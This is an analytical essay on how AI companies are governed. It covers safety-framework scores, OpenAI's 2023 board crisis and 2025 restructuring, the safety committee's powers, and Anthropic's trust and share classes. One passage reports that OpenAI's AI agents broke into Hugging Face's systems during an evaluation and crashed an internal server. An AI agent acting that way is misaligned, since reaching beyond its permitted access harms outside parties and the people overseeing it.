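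A separate committee could choose the first members, who would then choose their successors. The company could allow members to be removed only by a special majority and for a stated reason such as misconduct, not for an unwelcome decision. Existing boards have had between 5 and 22 members. Larger boards can cover more subjects but may struggle to agree. Part-time members are easier to recruit, but a board that meets twice a year cannot judge a release planned for the following week.

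Voting and meeting rules can weaken a board without changing its formal powers. A high quorum or majority requirement makes it harder to reach any decision, and a board that can meet only at the company's request may not meet in time to respond to an emergency. The default also determines what happens when the board is divided. A release that needs the board's approval is delayed, while one that the board must vote to stop goes ahead.

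Members also need money and information that executives cannot easily withhold. Funding them several years in advance reduces the threat of a budget cut. Managers' reports may be too optimistic and whistleblowers' complaints too pessimistic, so members should be able to question staff directly, read internal audit reports and hire their own experts. Much of this work overlaps with what directors and auditors should already do, but the duplication is worthwhile if a missed problem could be disastrous.

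### What AI developers have promised

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the organisation SaferAI assessed what 12 developers had promised in their safety frameworks, the published policies for managing catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard, and gave vague promises less credit than firm ones.

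Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. A developer that combined the best practices found across the 12 developers would have scored 75% for governance. Most developers could therefore improve a great deal by adopting promises that other companies have already made.

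Stelling and colleagues found board-level risk committee oversight at three developers. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90%. Anthropic scored 25% because its board approved the safety policy and received reports on models but had no dedicated risk committee. OpenAI's score reflected a promise that its board's safety committee could demand information and that the board could reverse management's decisions.

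Oversight outside the board was even rarer. Anthropic scored 75% for its trust, Google DeepMind scored 10% for an unclear reference to governance bodies, and the other ten scored nothing. Of the five features, Anthropic's score mostly reflected the information its trust would receive. Anthropic promised to consult the trust about policy changes and send it safety reports, but the framework left the final decision on a model to the chief executive and another senior officer, so the trust could not use it to block a release.

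Seven of the 12 developers scored zero for internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. These gaps also limit the information available, which could weaken a board committee even if it has ample formal powers.

The scores cover written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. The assessment used Anthropic's May 2025 policy. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause on its own if safeguards fell short, although it published a long explanation. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils in an earlier framework, but the version that Stelling and colleagues scored referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Because that version does not name the body responsible,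 outsiders cannot ask who appoints or removes it.

Some of these promises now have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That is little compared with the profit from a major model, and fining companies for breaking their own promises may encourage them to promise less.

### Publishing who can stop a decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each AI company publish a map of who can stop a training run, a release or an AI agent that is already running. The map would name the people who hold each power, the people who can override them and the body that must be told about an override. The company would also report how many important decisions it recorded, and how many of those were challenged, changed as a result of a challenge, or stopped. One company could do this without waiting for a new law or for its rivals.

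They consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number stopped. Suppose two companies each record 200 important decisions in a year and stop none. At the first, staff challenged 30 decisions and executives changed 12 of them. At the second, nobody challenged anything. The first company probably has a working check, while the second may have excellent plans or frightened staff. Counting only the decisions stopped would not distinguish the two companies, as with the Senate's veto in Hamilton's account.

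A company could inflate these figures by recording trivial objections and making trivial changes. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor to keep the full records and inspect a sample, with public summaries that leave out sensitive details and the names of junior staff who objected. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the idea.

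Publication would make it harder for a company to advertise an oversight body that can only give advice, and it would give investors, customers and regulators something specific to ask about. It would not give anyone a new power to stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to report whether anyone has used each power to stop a decision, or tested it in front of an independent observer. A company that had never halted a release could rehearse a halt, and the observer could record how long it took and whether anyone tried to override it.

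## OpenAI: a nonprofit that appoints the company's board

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and by 2023 Microsoft had agreed to invest $13 billion in it. The nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation. Its directors owed their duties to the mission instead of to investors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. They did so in November 2023 but reversed the decision within a week.

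### Five days in November 2023

Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside members were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

These four had come to distrust what Altman told them. Toner later said that they had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in the spring of 2026, Sutskever testified that he had written a report on Altman at other directors' request. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that did not favour the safe development of AGI (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership*,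 2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, trace what happened next.

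- Friday, November 17. The four directors dismissed Altman by 4–0, at a meeting that Brockman did not attend. They announced only that he had not been consistently candid with them, which had hindered their work, and that they had lost confidence in him. They removed Brockman as chairman but kept him as president, and he resigned the same day. Murati became interim chief executive.
- Saturday, November 18. Staff and investors pressed for Altman's return, and press reports said that the directors now wanted him back.
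- Sunday, November 19. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch.
- Monday, November 20. Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who came.
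- Tuesday, November 21. Late that evening OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. D'Angelo would stay on the board, alongside Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

Neither Altman nor Brockman got a board seat at first, though Altman regained his in March 2024. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

The staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many employees thought the directors were wrong. According to an account published by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected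 to care less about safety.

### Why the right to dismiss was not enough

The directors had the legal authority to remove Altman. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for the new board, found that removing him was within their discretion, although his conduct did not require it. The four conditions for a working check (information, motive, power and durability) help explain why the directors were defeated anyway.

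The directors plainly had a motive. They acted against a celebrated chief executive a year after the release of ChatGPT, when a board should be at its weakest under Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model.

The directors' information was much worse. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (Piedmont Exedra). WilmerHale concluded that the directors had not realised that dismissing Altman would destabilise the company (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). They had acted quickly, without warning important partners or hearing Altman's side.

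Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the court he had no warning and could not get a clear explanation from the directors afterwards. He called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup".

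Above all, the directors could not make dismissal a real loss for Altman. A dismissed chief executive normally loses the company, but within three days Altman had another laboratory at Microsoft, and almost all of his staff were ready to join him there. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, so it could have carried on much of the work. Even Murati, the directors' first choice as interim chief executive, did not stay on their side. She signed the staff letter, and Fortune (2026) reported that she exchanged texts with Altman during the crisis, warning him at one point that things looked "very bad".

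Sutskever testified that he voted to reinstate Altman because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. A sincere director could come to that view. Suppose he valued OpenAI at 100 under a better chief executive, 60 under Altman and zero without staff. Dismissing Altman would then make sense only if the chance of losing the staff was below 40%. On Friday the directors seem to have thought it was far lower, but by Monday about 96% of the employees had signed the letter.

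The check also did not last beyond its first use. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left the board. The jury in 2026 saw texts in which Altman and Nadella, the head of OpenAI's largest investor, discussed new directors who would supervise Altman. Campbell testified that the new directors did not seem to have the same kind of safety experience as the old ones.

The board might have done better if it had lined up a permanent successor, given the staff some evidence and told Nadella first, as he thought it should have. But Microsoft wanted to protect its investment, and word of a call to Nadella might have reached Altman before the vote. Preparation also would not have removed Microsoft's job offers or the employees' interest in the share sale. The case therefore does not settle the argument with Fried and Reiter over whether such guardians have too much power or too little.

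WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about safety. That distinction is harder to maintain because Sutskever complained about both in his report. A board cannot easily separate trust from safety when it has to rely on the chief executive's word about safety testing.

### What the trial settled

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a rival, sued in 2024. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a charity, and asked the court to remove both men and unwind the for-profit company. On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the case, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal.

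The jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had violated the nonprofit's mission, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. No court has therefore ruled on whether the sworn testimony about 2023 is accurate, and several of the witnesses had fallen out with Altman.

The experts also disagreed. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side had hired, said that the nonprofit had given up value to Microsoft and others without properly assessing what it got in return. Two other law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, said they had no problem with the for-profit company, and either could cite the nonprofit's stake, which had grown to around $200 billion.

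The case shows that a private lawsuit adds little restraint. Musk's main claim had a three-year time limit, he had an obvious commercial interest in winning, and the trial came years after most of the decisions he objected to. The judge also excluded most questions about the role state officials played in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, so the trial did not test the arrangement that now governs the company.

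### The terms of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the company and making the nonprofit a separate charity working on health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, and Delaware's represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Both pressed for changes, and OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation.

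California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on conditions. The conditions appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares. While it does, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs its written approval to change the mission, to sell the business or to create most other kinds of share that carry a vote on directors.
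- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not take shareholders' financial interests into account at all.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, not the company. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and must receive whatever its directors receive. At least one more foundation director had to be off the company's board within a year.
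- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The nonprofit gave up much in return. Not For Private Gain, a group of legal advocates and former OpenAI staff who opposed the restructuring, compared the two structures in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

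| Feature | Before October 2025 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When the mission comes before profit | In all decisions | In safety and security decisions |
| The nonprofit's control of the business | Direct control over management | Choice of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI if OpenAI builds it | The nonprofit | The company, subject to those powers |
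| The nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% of the shares, plus all profits above a cap on investors' returns | 26% of the shares, plus a right to more if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |
| State oversight | General supervision of a charity | The same, plus 20 specific commitments |

The most unusual term is the rule about considering only the mission. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion company, this rule would require directors to refuse the risky release once the chance of catastrophe passed about 2%, instead of the roughly 17% that suits shareholders.

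The rule does not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". The foundation also has a large investment in the company. In the same example, at a 5% risk of catastrophe, an owner of a quarter of the company expects to gain $35 billion from a gamble that costs society $310 billion. The foundation's directors must not consider that money when they make decisions about safety, but the foundation's right to extra shares gives them one more reason to want fast growth.

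The foundation can also surrender its Class N shares, since the memorandum leaves that choice to its board. A surrender would probably count as a change of control and so require notice to California, but the attorney general would have to persuade a court to block it.

### How the safety committee has used its powers

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified at the Musk trial that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" (transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026). He said the committee's requests for more information before its final review had also delayed releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

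This is better evidence than exists for most oversight bodies at AI companies, because the committee has used its power and kept it. Delaying a release is a much smaller step than dismissing the chief executive. Employees have little reason to resign over a model that comes out three weeks late, so the directors can threaten a delay without risking the company. But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean executives respect the committee, or that the delays mattered little to them.

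The rules are unclear about what happens if the committee does nothing. Under the memorandum, the foundation and the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security. But Stokel-Walker explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, leaves the release decision to the chief executive or a delegate unless the committee steps in. If the company needs the committee's approval, it must hold a model back until the members agree, but if the committee only has a right to intervene, the company can release the model while they disagree. OpenAI has not published the contract, which might show which rule applies.

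A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened while unreleased models were being evaluated, so a power over releases would not have prevented it. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, but the committee could act only on what it knew.

There was time to act before the break-in. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that they did not need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and on July 7 the company resumed the tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the break-in. Kolter's right to see the company board's papers would not have helped if managers had not told that board either. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

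The committee would depend less on managers if it had its own staff. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation had staff overseeing the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires only that March, mostly to give out grants, and in September it still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization".

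The foundation could change this without anyone's permission. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the staff, research access and AI models that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Few overseers have such a strong claim on the resources of the organisation they oversee. If the committee is short of staff, the most likely reason is that the foundation's directors have not insisted on more.

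A few full-time investigators could also talk directly to researchers. Employees who are nervous about raising a concern with managers may still answer the committee's questions. Such conversations might matter more since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. That month, according to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano became the second, attending the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Until 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend. His appointment met the states' requirement for another separate director about a month before the deadline.

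Christiano understands the technology and also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His professional standing therefore does not depend on Altman, as Dahlström and Lapuente recommend in their argument about separate careers.

Only two of the foundation's eleven directors, Kolter and Christiano, are not voting directors of the company, so the foundation still has little power to act against the company's board. Suppose four of the company's nine voting directors want to dismiss Altman and five support him. If everyone votes, including Altman, the four could join Kolter and Christiano on the foundation's board and win by six votes to five. The foundation could then replace some of Altman's supporters on the company's board. If six of the nine support him, his opponents lose even with Kolter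 and Christiano, because they have only five of the eleven votes.

Kolter and Christiano would therefore change the result only if the company's board split five to four. If two more separate directors were added, the foundation's board would have thirteen members, and the four separate directors would need only three dissenters from the company's board to form a majority of seven.

Most of the nine were also recent appointments, as calculated earlier in the discussion of co-option, and many have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six foundation directors with such ties. Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company and the banks that David Vélez and Robin Vince run are large customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

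These ties don't prove that a director would put OpenAI's profits first, and experienced executives will often have business with a company that large. But a customer who wants good terms or early access to a model has some reason to stay friendly with OpenAI's managers. The states require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but they let the company's own board judge whether a relationship compromises a director's independence. They also require annual training for people who serve on both boards, which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

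### Whether the states make the structure firmer

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had no powerful ally. A foundation director who objects to a release today can cite a rule in the company's charter, backed by two attorneys general with specific promises to enforce. Angry employees cannot force an attorney general to resign. If the company released a model against the committee's decision, California could take the matter to a court in San Francisco. California and OpenAI must both agree to end the memorandum, which makes it more durable than a board policy.

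The attorneys general can also monitor OpenAI more closely than before. Its senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of the foundation's board must be available twice a year. The attorney general can hire experts to examine a major transaction at the foundation's expense. Despite its objections, Not For Private Gain said in 2025 that this might produce more state oversight in practice than the old structure, although the states now supervise a nonprofit with less control over the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the terms protect the public better than OpenAI's earlier proposals.

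Enforcement is easiest against an open breach, such as a release that ignored the committee. It would be much harder if the committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The attorney general would have to prove why the directors approved it, which is why Not For Private Gain proposes that the committee record its reasons when it makes a decision. Enforcement could also come too late, because a court case could take months and a company can release a model in a day.

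The states have their own interests. California's memorandum opens with several paragraphs about the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to the state, and its first condition is that the headquarters stay there. An elected official may hesitate to damage such an employer. Still, both attorneys general have said they will keep watching, and the Delaware attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, has pointed to her office's record of going to court.

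There is little public evidence that OpenAI is keeping its commitments. In its September review, Not For Private Gain classed only five of 20 commitments as clearly met, including the committee's power to halt releases. It presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight, mostly because nothing suggested otherwise. It considered three potentially broken: the rule about considering only the mission, the duty to provide resources and the independent majority. The rest were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The group opposed the restructuring, which may have biased its judgements, especially its use of the Hugging Face incident as a sign that the company had not put the mission first, since such an incident can also result from honest mistakes. However, readers who distrust the group cannot check most of the commitments themselves.

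The strongest objection to the new structure is that money could influence the directors. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Pressure from losses may be even greater. OpenAI expected revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 but was on course to use up $45 billion in cash, according to press reports summarised in NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). In early December Brockman told employees that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months.

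Halting an important model in these conditions could endanger the next funding round, and with it the salaries, computing power and charitable grants that depend on the company's success. In 2023 the directors backed down when they believed persisting would destroy OpenAI. The same belief could lead the safety committee to approve a release, and state officials could not easily tell that decision from a sincere judgement that the model was safe.

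### A share listing still to come

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026, that it had confidentially filed paperwork to list its shares but had not decided when to do so (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). As of December 5, it planned to list in 2027 but had set no date. Because OpenAI has not yet listed, a listing has not changed the terms it agreed with the states. Not For Private Gain's September review found no amendments to the company's charter since the restructuring.

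The foundation would have to approve new shares that weakened its control, and California would get 21 days' notice of any amendment that materially reduced the rights of the Class N shares. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm in advance that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive a listing.

A listing could also weaken the foundation without changing any of those rights. Other shareholders can already remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the foundation opposes a removal with 26% of the shares, about 90% of the other votes must favor it. If new share issues reduced the foundation's holding to 15%, about 78% would be enough.

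Shareholders who won such a vote would not gain the seat, because the foundation would appoint the replacement. They would need votes in two different years to remove five of the nine voting directors. But a director who had seen investors remove a colleague for blocking a release might be less willing to block the next one.

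## Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and public shareholders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust restrains the company mainly by choosing directors. Unlike OpenAI's foundation, it cannot halt the release of a model. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, the company had about 300 employees and its founders had no special votes. Anthropic kept the trust when it listed its shares in November 2026, but issued a new share that gives its seven founders a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters.

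### How the trust works

The trust has five seats, for people with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company chose the first trustees, and the trustees in office choose new ones. The main account of the design is *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, a law professor and two corporate lawyers who helped Anthropic draft the trust. Most trusts serve particular beneficiaries, but this one is a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue a goal. Its goal matches the public benefit in Anthropic's charter, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

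The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect directors and gives them few other rights. At first they could elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or as the company raised set amounts of money. Anthropic therefore committed to giving up control of the board while it was still small, which is the right time to do so under Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model.

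The board later grew to seven seats, and the trust can fill four of them. Its appointees first became a majority on April 14, 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The three earlier appointees were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur.

The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues say that the company may refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense far greater than the benefit. The trustees also get advance notice of some major decisions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter just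 before the listing. The trustees can't veto a decision by virtue of this notice, but they can raise it with the directors before it is carried out.

Trustees serve one-year terms, and the other trustees decide whether to renew them. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, but they don't have to follow the advice. Within a year, the other trustees could remove someone who had grown too close to management, but they could also remove a lone critic they found tiresome.

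Enforcement is weaker than at OpenAI, where two state attorneys general can hold the foundation to its terms. Anthropic can sue to enforce its trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They might well sue trustees who cost the company money, but they have much less reason to sue trustees who approve of everything. Morley and colleagues mention no similar right for the public.

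### Whether the trust could bring down a chief executive

During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. A spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said she thought a similar crisis could happen at the company.

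Hadfield's answer looks better now that the trust fills most of the board. The trustees still cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, but the directors can. If the three directors elected by the founders all supported him, dismissing him would require the votes of all four of the trust's directors. If each of the four had an independent 80% chance of voting to dismiss him, the chance that all four would do so is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The trustees could raise that chance by replacing a reluctant director with a more willing one, since Class T stock carries the right to remove directors as well as elect them.

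That route is slow, and Amodei would probably hear of it. The delay would allow time to prepare people for the news, and OpenAI's directors suffered for not doing that. But it would also give Amodei time to organise his supporters, who under the new structure can vote as well as resign.

### Five classes of shares

The offering closed on November 20, 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), it consisted of 1,127 million Class A shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Class A shares are the only ones the public can buy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for the offering, lists four other classes.

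| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits and assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General shareholder matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
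| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |

Class N keeps large suppliers out of shareholder votes. Without it, Amazon and Google would have influence both as shareholders and as the source of much of Anthropic's computing power. They still have influence as suppliers. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's, according to reporting that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a commentary on the filing on his blog, thezvi.

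Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. Class N shares carry no votes, so Anthropic's managers cannot use the fund's shares to support themselves in an election.

### One share for seven founders

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how the LLC uses the Class F share, and a majority normally decides, although some decisions need more. The share's voting weight adjusts automatically, so Class F casts 50.1% of the general vote however many Class A shares Anthropic issues.

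Control therefore depends very little on ownership. In the earlier example of shares with ten votes each, founders needed at least 9.1% of a company to win every vote. Lichtenberg points out that Anthropic's founders could each give away 98% of their shares and keep their say over Class F. However, before the listing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that the arrangement would last only while at least three founders kept a minimum holding of shares.

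If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A shareholders vote 55% to 45% in favour, the Class F votes also split 55 to 45 and the proposal passes. The other shareholders therefore decide the outcome when the founders are divided, provided enough of them vote, which gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences in private first.

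No single founder has the control that Zuckerberg has at Meta or Musk at SpaceX. The other six could outvote Amodei, and just four of them could refuse to re-elect him as a director, but they would need a reason to do so. All six hold senior jobs at a company he runs, and one is his sister. Money is unlikely to stop them, since each founder's shares were worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price, but friendship might, because some of them have known each other for more than a decade. Fracassi and Tate's findings on directors with ties to the chief executive suggest that such a group will be slow to act against a member.

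Libnanews, a Lebanese news site that examined the final prospectus, reports that the founders can lose control if the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 days in a row. That starts a 450-day transition, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share for nothing. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

This is a sunset tied to an event rather than a date. It solves the problem of heirs that Bebchuk and Kastiel raised about SpaceX, because the share disappears instead of passing to the founders' families. But control can become much more concentrated before the share disappears. Only founders who remain members vote, so if four of them left, two of the remaining three, possibly the Amodeis, could direct 50.1% of the votes.

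After Class F ends, Class A shareholders will elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Even if the trust no longer chose any directors, investors would have to win at two annual meetings to replace a majority of a seven-member board.

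### Who elects the directors

Popular AI (2026) observes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust and Founder LLC can between them elect the whole board. They vote separately.

Kreps left the board in May 2026, leaving one of the trust's seats vacant. The trustees fill it by agreeing on a candidate and voting their one share. Founder LLC and Class A shareholders have no vote in that election. Mowshowitz notes that one of the trust's four seats is "trickier" than the others. Any limit on the trustees' freedom to fill that seat would matter, because the other three are not a majority of the seven-seat board.

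For the other three seats, the founders' 50.1% decides the result unless they deadlock. Each founder also owns Class A shares and can vote them freely. After the offering, each founder's own shares carried about 1.6% of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Suppose four founders support a candidate and every other shareholder, including the other three founders, opposes them.

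| Votes | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Class F share, directed by four of the seven founders | 50.1% | 0% |
| The four founders' own Class A shares | 6.4% | 0% |
| The other three founders' Class A shares | 0% | 4.8% |
| All other Class A shares | 0% | 38.7% |
| Total | 56.5% | 43.5% |

The four founders win the vote comfortably with roughly 6% of the company's shares. If all seven founders agree, they have about 61% of the votes. Buyers in the offering paid $93.5 billion for about 7.5% of the votes, and they cannot elect any director while the founders agree.

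Founders can also give shares to charity and keep the votes. Charitable funds own 4.6 million of the shares in Amodei's reported holding, but he has a permanent right to vote them. These shares are a tiny fraction of his holding, but the founders have pledged to give away most of what they own, and similar arrangements for later gifts could let them keep far more votes.

### Who can change or end the trust's powers

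Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a major change to the trust under the 2023 design. The trustees could agree on it with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also make the change without the trustees. The lawyers call this third route a failsafe, and the required majority was to grow over time.

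Before the listing, that majority was reportedly 85% of shareholder votes, so holders of just over 15% could block a change. The founders each held between 3.6% and 3.7% of Class A stock before the offering, or about a quarter between them. If votes were roughly proportional to those holdings, the founders together could have stopped investors from ending the trust, but would have needed about 80% of the other votes to end it themselves.

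Outsiders could not easily verify the rule. The analysis by loops found nothing in the company's charter in October 2026 that let shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

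The listing changed the balance of power. Libnanews explains that the final prospectus sets conditions for amending Class T that are separate from the general vote. A founder majority in an ordinary shareholder vote is therefore not enough to abolish it. But Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' voting power depends on Class E, which Anthropic describes as voting only on "certain limited matters". The earlier Business Standard report said employees would receive tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

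If Mowshowitz is right, the power to remove the trust has moved from investors to people who work at the company. Public investors could not use the kill switch that Fried and Reiter wanted them to hold, or stop the founders and staff from using it. Outside shareholders were never likely to be the trust's strongest defenders, so losing their veto may not weaken it much. It matters more that the company's leaders no longer need the agreement of anyone outside the company to remove the trust.

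The founders need their staff's consent to remove the trust. If the trust's directors blocked a release and the founders wanted to remove the trust in response, employees who thought the release dangerous could save the trust by refusing. This power restrains the founders, and OpenAI's staff do not have it in the same form. But if the staff sided with the founders, as almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman, they could remove the trust by a lawful vote without having to threaten to resign.

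Mowshowitz reports that employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares each employee has pledged to charity. This favours people who have given up some personal profit, which is sensible if the aim is to reduce the influence of money. It also favours early employees, who probably received the most shares and know the founders best. A safety researcher who joined in 2026 may have very few votes, however much they know about the model in question.

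Class E expires when Class F does. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees would then lose their combined power to overrule the trust, so the trust should be more secure after most founders have left than while they are in charge.

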